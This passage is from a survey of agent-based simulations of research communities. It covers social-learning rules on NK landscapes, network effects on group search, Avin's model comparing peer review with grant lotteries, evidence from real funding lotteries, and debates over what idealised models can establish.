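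The simulations used two kinds of landscape. In the first, the program drew every value at random, so a change that helped one scientist might well harm another whose related beliefs were different. In the second, a choice was worth more when more of the choices around it matched it. With K = 2, for example, a 1 with a 1 on one side and a 0 on the other is worth 2/3, because two of the three choices are 1s. Strings of all 1s or all 0s score highest. The table gives average scores for strings of 96 choices.

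| K | Unrelated values, alone | Unrelated values, social | Related values, alone | Related values, social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.92 in 994 steps | 0.94 in 508 steps |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.90 in 995 steps | 0.93 in 253 steps |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.90 in 989 steps | 0.92 in 215 steps |
| 48 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.93 in 917 steps | 0.97 in 184 steps |

With unrelated values, social learning barely affected the scores, changing the average by no more than 0.03 at any combination of N and K. Alexander and colleagues say it made "absolutely no difference", which is slightly too strong. Most of the small differences for K between 2 and 8 favoured social learning, and with 100 runs per setting, a gap like the one at K = 8 is probably not due to chance.

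They also warn that social learning may do harm on such landscapes. The two-choice example shows how it can harm an individual, but hardly any harm appears in these averages. A scientist who has adopted a bad change can reverse it when she next reconsiders that belief. The scientists also probably become alike very quickly, since every successful change spreads to everyone. Once they hold nearly the same beliefs, a change that helps one will usually help the rest. The community then behaves much like a single climber who can try many changes at once, and it too gets stuck on a local peak.

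With related values, social learning mainly saved time. At K = 8, scientists who learned from others reached a score of 0.93 in 253 steps, while those working alone took 995 steps to reach 0.90. Because 995 is so close to the 1,000-round limit, many of the lone scientists were probably still improving when their runs ended, so the limit may also explain the small difference in score.

Alexander and colleagues conclude that whether social learning helps depends on the shape of the landscape, which we know very little about. They expect social learning to help when a problem breaks down into separate parts, or when it needs a range of skills that no single person has. On Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape, neighbouring approaches are so closely related that a colleague's success is good evidence about where to go next. Even so, the repaired controls, who learned nothing from their colleagues,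 did better there than either followers or mavericks.

### When a published result is wrong

In a note, Alexander and colleagues consider, but do not simulate, what might happen if scientists sometimes misjudged the approaches they tried. Suppose a scientist visits a peak and publishes too low a value for it. The others believe that value until one of them visits the same approach and measures it correctly. Mavericks avoid approaches that someone has already tried, so if errors are common enough, they might miss the peak for a very long time.

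Under Weisberg and Muldoon's rules, followers would probably miss a peak wrongly reported as low too, because the report would keep them away. They would correct a false high report, because it would attract them and they would then see the true value. Controls could still climb to a wrongly dismissed peak as if nobody had been there.

Suppose one in ten visits to a good approach makes it look worthless, and that errors are independent. If nobody repeats a visit, the community has a 10% chance of losing each good approach it tries. If three scientists try the same good approach, the chance that all three misjudge it is 1 in 1,000. But a community that visits every approach three times can try only a third as many with the same effort, so how much repetition is worthwhile depends on how common errors are and how much remains unexplored.

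A single false report does little damage on a smooth hill, because the approaches around the summit are nearly as good and will still attract attention. On a very rugged landscape, an excellent approach may have only mediocre neighbours, so one false report could hide it completely.

### Following any better colleague

Copying a whole approach avoids the fall from 0.8 to 0.2, but everyone in the group may adopt the same approach before anyone has properly explored the alternatives. Wu (2023) asked in *Better than Best* whether a community would do better if its members did not always copy the most successful colleague they knew of.

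She simulated two communities of 100 scientists each, on the same landscape of 20 choices, with the same starting approaches and the same network of contacts. In each network, any scientist had a fixed probability, p, of being able to see any other's approach. The two communities followed different rules for copying:

- Under the "best" rule, a scientist copies the highest-scoring approach among her contacts.
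- Under the "better" rule, she picks at random any contact who scores higher than she does and copies that contact's approach.

The scientists could copy only every Vth round, where V ranged from 1 to 5. In the other rounds, or if none of her contacts was doing better, a scientist changed one randomly chosen part of her approach and kept the change if it raised her score. Wu ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of K, V and p.

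The "best" community was ahead at first and usually agreed on an approach sooner, but the "better" community ended with a higher score. In one typical setting (K = 10, V = 3, p = 0.5), both had settled within 30 rounds. Scientists who all copy the leader soon gather around one approach and the local peak beside it. Those who copy any better colleague spread over several decent approaches and have time to improve each one before the group settles. Wu shows the scores in charts rather than numbers, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

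The "better" rule was most useful where scientists had many contacts. With K = 5 and V = 5, the final score of the "best" community fell markedly as the network became denser, while the "better" community's score stayed high. Limiting contact between scientists would also preserve variety, but critics have called that impractical, and Wu suggests the "better" rule as an alternative. Following the rule is also less demanding than being a maverick, because a scientist never has to accept a lower score than she already has.

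The "better" community finished ahead in over 74% of the settings, including all those in which scientists copied less often than once a round. Wu explains the exceptions with an example of five approaches, A to E, ordered from least to most significant. The scientists start at A, B and C. Small changes to B lead to D, and small changes to C lead to E. Under the "best" rule, everyone moves to C and eventually finds E. Under the "better" rule, some scientists gather at B. If they find D before anyone finds E, the whole community may move to D and never discover E. When scientists copy less often, they are more likely to find both D and E before they next compare results.

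Wu also tested a mixed community in which 40% of the scientists followed the "better" rule. It outperformed the all-"best" community but did worse than the all-"better" one. Within the mixed community, the "best" scientists scored higher at the start, and everyone ended on the same approach. The "best" scientists benefited from the variety their colleagues maintained without accepting lower early scores themselves, so a scientist who cares only about her own results has little reason to follow the "better" rule.

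In Wu's simulations, the most successful community was one in which everyone followed the same, slightly less selective rule. Replacing some of its members with scientists who copied only the best made it less successful. This supports a coordinated change in how a whole field treats its leading approach more than it supports adding a few unusual people for cognitive diversity. Wu reports that the philosopher Kevin Zollman has replicated most of her findings.

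She also draws on feminist philosophers of science, who argue that people from different social groups tend to approach problems differently. An approach from a marginalised group may look unimpressive because few people have had the resources to develop it, even though a similar approach would be excellent. Bringing such approaches into a community does little good if everyone who holds them soon switches to the mainstream, because someone has to keep exploring similar approaches long enough to find out what they lead to.

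### Who can see whose work

Wu adapted her model from David Lazer and Allan Friedman's 2007 model, in which agents follow the "best" rule on an NK landscape. Lazer and Friedman varied the network through which agents learned of one another's solutions. They compared a fully connected network, where every agent could see all the others, with a lattice, where each could see only a few neighbours and a good solution took many steps to spread. The fully connected group did worse in the long run. It adopted the first good solution so quickly that it stopped searching elsewhere, while distant parts of the lattice kept improving different solutions.

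Experiments with people gave less consistent results. Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, asked people to guess numbers and showed them their own scores and those of their neighbours in a network. In one experiment, group members tended to settle on similar guesses even when another guess was equally good. This resembles the convergence in Lazer and Friedman's model.

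Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, found the opposite effect of network structure. In each of their 256 web experiments, 16 people searched for the best solution to a complex problem. The hidden landscape was a 100-by-100 grid with one main peak and many lesser ones created by random unevenness. They arranged the players in eight different networks. Groups in networks that spread information quickly explored more and did better than groups in slow ones.

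The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Mason and Watts compared a narrower range of networks. None of their eight networks let everyone see everyone else, the arrangement that did badly in Lazer and Friedman's simulation. People may also copy in different ways than simulated agents do.

Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, tested the second explanation. They simulated groups of 100 agents on NK landscapes with 15 choices, using the eight networks from the human experiment, the fully connected network and the lattice. In each of 200 rounds, an agent looked at the solutions of a few contacts and considered either the highest-scoring or the most common one, depending on the simulation. She copied it only if it was better than her own, and otherwise tried changing one of her choices.

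On rugged landscapes (K = 7 in the main results), slow networks did better when agents copied the highest-scoring solution, as in Lazer and Friedman's model, while fast networks did better when agents copied the most common one, as in the human experiment. Agents who copy the highest-scoring solution already agree quickly, and a fast network makes them agree too soon. The most common solution is often no better than what an agent already has, so agents who try to copy it spend more time searching for themselves and need a fast network to spread the good solutions they find.

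Some evidence suggests that players in the human experiment did look for common solutions. Each player could see the solutions of three others and was disproportionately likely to copy one that two or all three of them had chosen. Barkoczi and Galesic acknowledge that nobody knows exactly what strategies the players used. But their simulations produced the same reversal when repeated on Mason and Watts's type of landscape, so the difference in landscapes cannot be the whole explanation.

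Copying the most common solution also gave better final results than copying the best one in all ten networks, provided each agent looked at only three contacts. Both rules gave worse results when each agent looked at nine. On a smooth landscape with one peak, agents eventually reached the summit under every rule, and those who copied the best solution got there fastest.

The success of the "better" rule has something in common with that of Wu's. A scientist following the "better" rule picks a random colleague rather than a random approach, so she is more likely to copy an approach that many colleagues share. Both rules let good approaches spread while preventing the whole community from immediately adopting a single high-scoring one.

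### Asking for advice instead of copying

Scientists also use their contacts for help with their own problems. In *Copy or collaborate?*, Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) built a model in which agents can either copy their contacts or get help from them. They found that this distinction could also explain the disagreement about networks.

Groups of 16 agents searched a rugged landscape of the kind Mason and Watts used. The program gave each agent and each square one of 100 skills at random. An agent could see the eight squares around her and any square within a distance of six that matched her own skill. When she copied, she moved to her best contact's position if it was higher than anything she could see. When she collaborated, she stayed where she was but could also see nearby squares that matched her contacts' skills, as if she had asked each of them what they would try next in her position.

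Groups arranged in a line did better than fully connected groups when agents only copied, but worse when they only collaborated. As the proportion of collaboration rose, the advantage shifted from the line to the fully connected network.

Earlier studies of networks had mostly overlooked a drawback of copying. On a rugged landscape, the best solution that anyone found was worse in a group that only copied than in a group whose members never communicated, because copying drew people away from parts of the landscape that they would otherwise have searched. But copying raised the average member's score, because good solutions spread to everyone. A group that needs a single breakthrough might therefore prefer its members not to copy, while a group whose members must each perform well needs some copying.

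Collaboration, by contrast, improved the best solution but left the weakest members further behind. Groups could avoid most of this trade-off by collaborating first and copying later. A fully connected group that collaborated for even one round out of ten before copying beat the line on both the best and the average score. One final round of copying was enough to bring everyone up to the level of the best member.

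Collaboration helps in this model because it lets agents see more of the landscape. By a rough count, an agent working alone can see nine squares besides her own, one in the middle of a line who asks both neighbours can see 11, and one who asks the whole group can see 23. In the main simulations, asking for advice carries no penalty and the advice is always correct, so more contacts are bound to help. When Akçakır and colleagues limited how many contacts an agent could consult at once, the advantage of dense networks shrank, but the main pattern remained.

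They also propose an experiment in which people could only copy, to see whether slow networks would then do better. Brackbill and Centola (2020) had already run something close to this in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*. They held 16 competitions in which data scientists worked on complex statistical modelling problems and adopted a solution only if it was better than their own. Groups with slow networks consistently found better solutions. This is the opposite of what Mason and Watts observed, but it matches what Lazer and Friedman's model predicts for people who use their contacts mainly to find a better solution to copy.

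## Models that add a funder: selection against lotteries

None of the models so far includes a funder. In academic science, far more people propose projects than funders can support, so grant panels determine much of what a field explores. Shahar Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* adds a funder to the landscape. On large landscapes, a funder that chose projects by lottery did better than one that chose the most promising proposals it could recognise.

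### Proposals, grants and a limited view

Each cycle in Avin's model represents a year, and a scientist works on one project for the two to seven years of her grant. Every project succeeds. When a project ends, its significance is added to the community's total, and the scientist applies for funding for the most significant neighbouring project. Scientists neither copy nor avoid one another, so communities differ only in how the funder chooses among applications.

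The landscapes are more rugged than Weisberg and Muldoon's. The program scatters hills of random height and width, one for every 100 patches, and places one scientist for every 200. A grid of 100 by 100 patches therefore has 100 hills and 50 scientists. Each year runs as follows:

1. Scientists whose grants have just ended become candidates.
2. Newcomers join them, each proposing a project at a random point on the landscape, until there are about as many candidates as there are scientists in the community.
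3. The funder awards as many grants as have just ended.
4. The winners start work, and the losers leave the simulation.

The budget therefore funds a fixed number of grants. Grants last five years on average, so about ten of the 50 scientists finish each year. They compete with about 40 newcomers for ten grants, so 20% of applicants succeed.

The funder knows the significance of a project only if somebody has worked on something similar. Each new project reveals its own patch and every patch within about two steps, 21 in all. After the first 50 projects, the funder therefore knows the significance of at most 1,050 of the 10,000 patches.

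Avin based this short range on a study by Boudreau and colleagues, who compared the novelty of research proposals with reviewers' scores. Proposals scored highest when about half their key terms were new to the field's literature, and scores dropped steeply when more than 70% were new. He assumed that a scientist who moves one step keeps 50–70% of her project's content, and concluded that panels would hardly ever fund a project three steps from past work.

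### How significance changes

On a fixed landscape, Avin's scientists would all climb to a peak and collect the same significance again with every grant. He prevents this with three processes:

- **Winner takes it all:** a completed project's significance drops to zero, because a second discovery of the same thing adds little.
- **Reduced novelty:** a breakthrough, meaning a completed project worth more than 70% of the landscape's maximum, also lowers the significance of similar projects.
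- **New avenues:** a breakthrough creates a new hill of random shape at a random place.

Pöyhönen's scientists also use up approaches, but gradually. Avin has his scientists use up an approach all at once because they spend years on each project.

New hills in Avin's model appear by themselves, and then someone has to land near them. In De Langhe's *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014), scientists have to spend their own labour on creating new theories, and they choose between doing so and contributing to an existing one. The expected value of a contribution to an existing theory is

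value = (A + 1)^α ÷ (P + 1)

where A is the number of scientists now working on the theory, P is the number of contributions they and others have already made, and α measures how much a theory gains from having many workers. Creating a new theory is always worth 1. If 100 scientists all work on one theory and α is 1.5, a further contribution is worth about 10 after the first round but only about 1 after the tenth. The higher the value of an option, the more likely a scientist is to choose it, so the community alternates between developing theories and looking for new ones without a funder's help. Avin's scientists can't leave exhausted ground except one step at a time. His model may therefore exaggerate how much exploration depends on the funder.

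### The funding rules

Avin compared five rules.

| Avin's name | Whom the funder chooses | What the rule represents |
|---|---|---|
| Best | The most significant proposals anywhere | A funder with perfect knowledge, as a benchmark |
| Best visible | The most significant proposals within its view; it rejects all others | Peer review |
| Old boys | Every former grant holder and no newcomers | The most conservative policy possible |
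| Lotto | Candidates drawn at random | A pure lottery |
| Triage | Half the grants as in peer review, half by lot among proposals outside its view | Peer review plus a fund for unfamiliar work |

The row of twelve approaches from the worked example, with significance 0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 2 and 0, shows how the funding methods differ. Suppose a scientist has completed approach 4, which is now worth nothing. The funder can see approaches 2 to 6 and has one grant to award. The scientist proposes approach 5, worth 1, one newcomer proposes approach 9, worth 2, and another proposes approach 12, worth 0.

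A funder with perfect knowledge picks approach 9. Peer review can't assess either newcomer, so it funds approach 5 and gains 1. A lottery also gains 1 on average, since (1 + 2 + 0) ÷ 3 = 1. The lottery's advantage comes later. If approach 9 wins the draw, the funder can then see as far as approach 11, and the next proposal will be for approach 10, worth 6.

Triage differs from the usual partial lottery, in which reviewers screen proposals and a draw decides among those that pass. Fang and Casadevall suggest such a system in *Research Funding* (2016). With money for 10% of applications, reviewers would pick the best 20–30% and a computer would draw the winners from those. Avin did not simulate this system. In his model, a screen that rejected every proposal outside the funder's view would keep funding on explored parts of the landscape, even if a lottery made the final choice.

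### Which rule gains the most

Avin measured the total significance each community had accumulated after 50 years. He plotted the totals in arbitrary units, so the rankings matter more than the amounts.

Every landscape in his simulations changed at least somewhat over time. The most stable had only the first process, in which completed projects lose their value, and there the funder with perfect knowledge did best. When all three processes were at work on a large landscape, the lottery and triage did about as well as perfect knowledge, while peer review and automatic renewal did worse. The choice of rule made a substantial difference only on landscapes of 100 by 100 patches or more.

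Surprisingly, a lottery can match perfect knowledge, probably because of crowding. Even a funder that knows what every project is worth today may send several scientists to the same hill, where the first breakthrough devalues the others' work before they finish. *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, an earlier version of the paper, also gives crowding as the reason peer review did worse than automatic renewal on a small landscape.

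In that version, the lottery did slightly worse than both rules on a 50 by 50 grid of patches and far better on a 500 by 500 grid. The number of scientists grew more slowly than the grid, so the funder saw a smaller share of the large landscape and missed more of the new hills. The published version keeps one scientist for every 200 patches at every size, yet grid size still affects the results. Avin's explanation is that there is more to explore relative to the size of the community, but this cannot apply to those runs, and he doesn't offer another.

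Avin also varied how far the funder could see, on a grid of 150 by 150 patches with all three processes. The lottery beat peer review when the range was two or three steps. Peer review did better as the range grew, but triage still beat it at four or five steps. These results suggest a funder that does not know how well its reviewers judge unfamiliar work would be safer with triage than with peer review or a lottery alone. But the evidence is limited, because he averaged only five runs for each rule and his landscapes differ from run to run.

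### Why peer review returns to explored ground

In Avin's model, reviewers neglect new ground even though they correctly judge every project they can see. Of the 40 newcomers who apply in the first round on the 100-by-100 grid, only about four propose projects the reviewers can see. The funder therefore picks ten winners from about 14 candidates, ten of whom are its former grant holders. A lottery picks from all 50 applicants and renews about two grants in ten.

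The funder learns little from each renewal, because a scientist who moves one step reveals only five to seven new patches, while a newcomer on unexplored ground reveals up to 21. A funder that backs familiar work therefore learns mostly about that work, and has much the same reasons to back more of it next year. Meanwhile, completed projects and breakthroughs reduce the value of the explored ground, and most new hills appear elsewhere.

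The renewal rates fit this explanation. Peer review renewed grants often, while the lottery and triage rarely did. The funder with perfect knowledge also rarely renewed grants, which suggests that better-informed reviewers would have renewed fewer. However, the model omits the usual reasons for renewing grants, such as a laboratory's accumulated skill and equipment.

Peer review might still appeal to a funder that has to account for each grant. It protected against very poor results better than the lottery did when only completed projects lost their value. That advantage mostly disappeared when all three processes were at work.

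### A lottery is not a fund for mavericks

Avin's scientists all follow the same rule, and none looks for neglected work. The lottery funds unfamiliar work only because the simulation scatters newcomers evenly across the landscape. In the first round on the 100-by-100 grid, about 36 of the 50 candidates propose projects outside the funder's view, so a lottery would give about 72% of the grants to unfamiliar work, compared with 50% under triage.

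Avin acknowledges that real applicants are not scattered like this, because their training and colleagues influence what they propose. Suppose only 5 of 100 applicants have contrarian projects. A lottery gives them about 5% of the grants on average, which may be more than a sceptical panel would, but it doesn't favour them over anyone else. It also doesn't cover the extra costs that Weisberg and Muldoon thought mavericks bear. If these five proposals were the only unfamiliar ones, triage would reserve half the money for them. When a field has few dissenters, removing the penalty against them therefore gives them much less money than deliberately funding them does.

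### The case for expert judgement

Michael Polanyi, a scientist and philosopher, defended peer review in 1962 while granting that it sometimes rejects excellent original work. The more original a project is, the harder it is to tell whether it is plausible, and he thought it worth losing a few good projects to keep out "cranks and dabblers". The philosopher Donald Gillies draws the opposite conclusion, because he thinks losing a rare great discovery is much worse than funding some projects that come to nothing.

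Avin's model cannot settle this dispute because it contains no cranks. Every project succeeds, no result misleads anyone, and all scientists are equally able. These assumptions are unfair to expert reviewers because they remove much of what reviewers are there to do. Avin says that his results do not extend to funders such as the Wellcome Trust that prefer to choose people over projects.

In other ways, the model's assumptions favor reviewers. They have all the information that past and present scientists could give them, never disagree, make no mistakes about projects within view, and take up nobody's time. Real panels fall short of this. *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* (Avin, 2018) describes an analysis of 2,705 proposals to Australia's main medical research funder, in which Graves and colleagues repeatedly resampled each panel's scores to see how far chance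 affected the result. Panels would always have funded 9% of the proposals and never funded 61%, while the other 29% would have won or lost depending on the sample.

Drawing lots for the uncertain 29% seems to make explicit the role that chance already plays, and it could be cheaper. According to a later survey that Avin cites, Australian researchers spent about 550 working years on applications for a single funding round, at a salary cost equal to 14% of the funder's budget. But uncertain scores still carry some information. When the statistician Boyle proposed lotteries for borderline school applicants, critics replied that if errors are random, the candidate with the higher score is still more likely to be the better one. This argument no longer holds if the errors are biased in one direction, for example against unfamiliar ideas.

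Boudreau and colleagues found such an error. Reviewers gave lower scores to more novel proposals but were not much less consistent about them. This supports Avin's claim that panels underfund novelty, but it doesn't fit a model in which panels see nothing beyond a certain distance. A funder could try to correct a known bias by adjusting scores or setting money aside, and still use what its reviewers know, which a pure lottery would not. Nintil's *Fund people, not projects IV*, an essay on a science-policy blog, reports that peer review predicts a project's later impact substantially better than chance, especially for the most influential papers, though it leaves much of the variation unexplained.

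Bedessem (2019), in *Should we fund research randomly?*, doubts that many projects are as isolated as Avin's model assumes. A project combines theories, experiments and techniques, some of which usually connect it to existing work. For example, when George Beadle and Edward Tatum studied the link between genes and enzymes in a mould, they chose to grow it without certain vitamins that food companies wanted to measure. Specialists in one field might have missed this use, so Bedessem suggests letting all researchers, and perhaps the public, vote on projects. The argument relies on examples rather than a count of how often such links occur. A contrarian with few allies would probably prefer a lottery, since, as Bedessem concedes, rare subjects might disappear under a vote if researchers could not show others the value of studying them.

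### What real grant lotteries have found

When Avin wrote *Mavericks and Lotteries* in 2018, three funding schemes for novel ideas were choosing some projects by lot. Two were in New Zealand, where the Health Research Council had begun its Explorer Grants in 2013, and the third was the Volkswagen Foundation's "Experiment!" programme in Germany. There were too few Explorer Grants to show much about results. The Volkswagen Foundation reported drawing between three and eleven projects by lot each year.

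Some funders use lotteries only to break ties. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications*, a study at the Swiss National Science Foundation, reports that panels used random selection for 8 of 134 applications. A lottery used so rarely can make close decisions fairer, but it will hardly change what a field explores.

In 2017 the Volkswagen Foundation introduced a procedure that relied more on chance. *To fund or not to fund?* describes how staff first checked that applications met the programme's criteria. An interdisciplinary jury then read anonymous versions, rejected those of poor quality and chose its favourites. The other good proposals went into a draw. The foundation commissioned Dagmar Simon and Martina Röbbecke, of the consultancy Evaconsult, to interview grant holders and compare the grants made before and after the change.

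*Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* (Parr, Sarfraz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of women and early-career researchers among grant holders rose, and that the jury's favourites and the projects drawn by lot did not differ on standard measures such as publications and patent applications. It also reports that 88% of the researchers who responded agreed that random selection clearly avoids conflicts of interest and unconscious bias. Times Higher Education's *German funder sees early success in grant-by-lottery trial* reports that grant holders also agreed that a lottery helps niche subjects. Simon explained that a typical jury might include only researchers from large disciplines, who may not appreciate ideas from smaller fields.

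Every project in the draw had already passed the jury's quality check. The comparison therefore suggests that the jury could not pick out the most productive of the good proposals, but it does not show whether the jury was right to reject the weak ones. Counts of papers and patents are also a poor test of a scheme for risky ideas, because one breakthrough may be worth more than many ordinary results. Comparing individual grants cannot test Avin's model, which predicts what a whole field will discover over decades.

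Germany's Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education held a lottery before peer review in its Freiraum programme, which pays for new ideas in university teaching and administration. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) studied the programme in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*. In 2024 the foundation received 6,033 outlines of at most 1,500 characters and selected 500 applicants by lottery, who could then submit full proposals. Reviewers assessed the 461 proposals submitted, and the foundation funded 152.

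Luebber and colleagues estimated that applicants, reviewers and staff spent €4.19 million worth of time on the 2024 round, 68% less than the €13.13 million if everyone willing to write a full proposal had done so. The higher figure depends on what applicants said they would have done. Women received 38.0% of the grants in 2022, before the lottery, and 46.6% and 47.4% in the two years after it began. These increases are statistically significant at the usual threshold only because the authors used a one-sided test. The 2022 round had also considered applications in order of arrival, so ending that practice may explain the change as much as the lottery does.

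Among applicants, 49.6% preferred the lottery and 47.8% a conventional procedure. Most liked the smaller workload, but only about a quarter thought the lottery would lead to better projects. Reviewers found the proposals about as good as they had expected. The study measured participation, costs and satisfaction, but not whether the projects were more original or more successful. Unconventional applicants who won the draw still had to persuade the reviewers.

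## What simplified models can and cannot establish

Avin bases his case for lotteries on a simulation, which trials of real lotteries have not tested. Funders who want to act on his results, or on those of any other landscape model, have to decide how much they can learn about a real community from an invented landscape with invented scientists. Philosophers of science disagree about this. Some think a model is useful if it shows how an effect could come about, even without data. Others trust results that hold up across many different models, and a third group says no model should guide policy until somebody has fitted it to a real community.

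### Showing how an effect could come about

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Philippe Verreault-Julien, defines a how-possibly explanation as a claim of the form "it is possible that p because q". Thoma's simulations provide one, namely that it is possible that a community makes valuable discoveries sooner because some members move away from their colleagues' work while others stay close to it. Claiming that this is why a particular field did well requires evidence about that field, but the claim about possibility does not.

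Such a claim is most useful against people who think the effect can't happen. *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, an online discussion of idealised models, gives the example of someone who believes that industry money corrupts science only by corrupting researchers. She is unlikely to accept without an explanation that money can also do harm by changing which research methods dominate a field, even if every researcher stays honest. A model can provide that explanation. For instance, a company might fund researchers whose methods already tend to favour its product, and they would then publish more and train more students. Anyone who explained this in enough detail to convince her would have more or less built a model.

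The philosophers Conor Mayo-Wilson and Kevin Zollman compare simulations to thought experiments. They argue that a modeller who only wants to show that something is possible can defend her assumptions as plausible, or point to simplified historical cases, without fitting the model to data. Simulations also have an advantage over thought experiments, since nobody can work out in their head what 400 interacting scientists will do over 1,000 cycles.

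A single model can also refute a universal claim. The repaired controls all followed the same rule and still searched the two-hilled landscape quickly, so a community does not always need cognitive diversity to search well. No data could change that, but a defender of diversity can reply that real research does not resemble a landscape with two smooth hills.

Frey and Šešelja (2018), in *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, object that calling the results how-possibly explanations does not make the simulations more valuable. Šešelja (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, distinguishes what could happen to an actual community if its circumstances changed from what is possible only in the sense that it involves no contradiction. When a modeller first publishes a highly simplified model, nobody knows which kind of possibility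 it shows. Šešelja calls such explanations "epistemically opaque" because the conditions under which the effect would occur are unclear. A funder could learn from Thoma's model that mixing types of scientist might help, without knowing whether it would help in her own field.

### Three checks on a simulation

The biologist Richard Levins pointed out in 1966 that every model contains false assumptions, and that it is often unclear whether a result comes from the realistic assumptions or depends on a false one (recounted in Fuller 2025). In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) say that modellers must show that their simplifying assumptions are either approximately true or not responsible for their main results. Muldoon and Weisberg had not yet done this for their own landscape model.

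Modellers can check a simulation in three ways. One is verification, which compares the program with the published description. The other two are forms of robustness analysis, which tests whether a result still holds when the model is changed.

| Check | What it catches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the program do what the paper says? | Coding errors | One wrong symbol made the followers of 2009 walk in circles. |
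| Does the result survive different numbers? | Results that hold only at particular settings | Zollman's advantage for sparse networks appears only when two hypotheses are almost equally good. |
| Does the result survive a different structure? | Results that depend on a simplification | Kitcher's and Strevens's scientists no longer divide their labour well if they cannot see what everyone else is doing. |

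In Zollman's simulations, scientists test two rival hypotheses and share their data with their contacts. Weisberg reports that communities with few connections reached the truth more often than fully connected ones, but that fully connected communities were about five times faster when they succeeded. In the original model, the two hypotheses had success rates of 0.5 and 0.501. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor later tried other values and found that sparse networks had an advantage in only a small part of the range. According to Šešelja, the result also disappears under some structural changes to the model.

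Muldoon and Weisberg ran the structural check on the models by Kitcher and Strevens. In those models, scientists earn credit according to how much they add to a project's chance of success, which leads them to spread out over several projects. But each scientist has to know how many people are working on every project, and Muldoon and Weisberg doubted that anyone knows this outside very small fields.

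They therefore scattered 500 agents over a torus of 35 by 35 units, where distance represented how easily two scientists could communicate. Each agent could see only colleagues within a given radius and had to choose between two projects. Both had the same reward and the same maximum chance of success, but one was harder and needed more people to reach that maximum. When everyone could see everyone, most members of a large community chose the harder project, as in Strevens's model. At a radius of 12 units or less, most chose the easier project. Below 7 units, nobody worked on the harder one.

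An agent with a radius of 12 can see roughly 185 of the 500 scientists, and one with a radius of 7 can see roughly 63. The original result therefore did not hold even when agents knew what more than a third of the field was doing. This is probably because an agent who sees few colleagues behaves as if her community were small, and in small communities everyone chose the easier project even with complete information.

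A model can pass all three checks and still not support the advice drawn from it. Aydinonat and colleagues distinguish the computer program, the model that a paper describes in words, and the philosophical argument that uses the model as one premise. In the 2009 paper, the assumption that mavericks cost more than followers appeared only in the argument, so even flawless code and fully robust results would not have proven the case for mixed communities.

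### What several models can show together

Aydinonat and colleagues defend landscape models as a family. Reijula, one of the colleagues, published a landscape model under the name Pöyhönen. They argue that critics who compare models with reality one at a time overlook what the models show together. Each model shows what follows from one set of assumptions, and comparing models shows which assumptions an effect depends on.

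On this view, a result that fails to reappear in another model is still informative. Mixed populations did better in Thoma's model only when scientists could see and move beyond neighbouring approaches, and in Pöyhönen's only when the landscape was rugged. A funder can use these conditions to decide what to find out about a field, such as how widely its researchers read, how easily they retrain, and how often a small change ruins a good method.

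This family of models can support a general claim when models with different structures agree. The best candidate is that a community facing a hard problem can get stuck if everyone quickly copies the current leader. Lazer and Friedman found this by varying the network, and Wu found it by varying the rule for copying. Sulik and colleagues saw something similar in highly conformist communities on a noisy grid. A programming accident is unlikely to explain all three results.

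*Explanatory Models Versus Predictive Models*, a paper about simplified models of how landforms develop, makes a similar case for robustness analysis. It argues that a model meant to explain need not match measurements as closely as one meant to predict. But scientists still need a way to reject bad explanations, and testing their robustness can provide one.

Comparing landscape models would be more informative if modellers changed one assumption at a time. But new models usually change the search rule, the shape of the landscape and the measure of success together, as Aydinonat and colleagues acknowledge. When two models give different results, it can be hard to tell which change caused the difference. Grid size also affected Avin's results, although Aydinonat and colleagues think results should not depend on details such as grid size or the order in which agents move.

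Agreement between models also can't reveal a mistake that they all share. In all the models, from the 2009 one to Avin's, scientists never disagree about the value of a known result. Models built this way could all lead to the same conclusion and still be wrong about a field whose members dispute what counts as a good result.

In *Highly idealized models of scientific inquiry as conceptual systems*, Pesonen (2024) values such models as a way to rethink how research communities behave. But models of scientific inquiry rarely connect with actual data, and Pesonen warns that theories and models may then reinforce each other without becoming more accurate.

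Aydinonat and colleagues themselves say that this family of models supports no single overall conclusion about diversity, and they call it "quite premature" to base science policy on simple models alone. They agree with many of the critics about policy, but cite a paper by Kummerfeld and Zollman as taking the opposite view.

### The case for requiring data

Thicke writes that "the plausibility established by most formal models of science is very weak", because real communities resemble the models only distantly. Martini and Fernández Pinto question the value of models when there is no empirical evidence that they resemble real science, but they argue that modellers could calibrate them by setting their inputs from data.

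The argument is strongest for funding decisions, because a funder needs to know how large an effect would be in her field and what she would give up to get it. Šešelja contrasts landscape models with UrbanSim, a set of city-planning models built on real data to help planners compare transport investments and other policies. Planners can use such a model to estimate the effect of changing one thing, and they have some reason to trust the estimate. Avin's totals, by contrast, are in arbitrary units.

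Calibration alone does not show that a model is right. Modellers also need to validate it by comparing its output with facts they did not use to build it. *Reproducing scientists' mobility* describes a simulation of scientists moving between workplaces. After calibrating it, the researchers compared its output with six sets of data they had held back, including the distances scientists moved and their career age when they moved. They reported a good match on all six for moves in Germany, France and the United Kingdom between 2000 and 2006.

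Landscape modellers could collect much of the data they need about scientists, but the landscape itself is much harder to measure. Weisberg listed the questions about scientists in 2010: how much work successful communities repeat, how scientists normally communicate, and how they choose their projects. He considered these mostly questions for psychologists and sociologists.

### Harnagel's calibrated model

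Harnagel (2018), in *A Mid-Level Approach to Modeling Scientific Communities*, tried to bring a landscape model closer to a real research system. Her "mid-level" models keep the simple structure of an abstract simulation but take some inputs from data. Her example is a model of grant funding that combines an epistemic landscape with bibliometric data (statistics from scientific publications) and the results of empirical studies of peer review. Avin had also drawn on a study of peer review, but the hills in his landscape were random.

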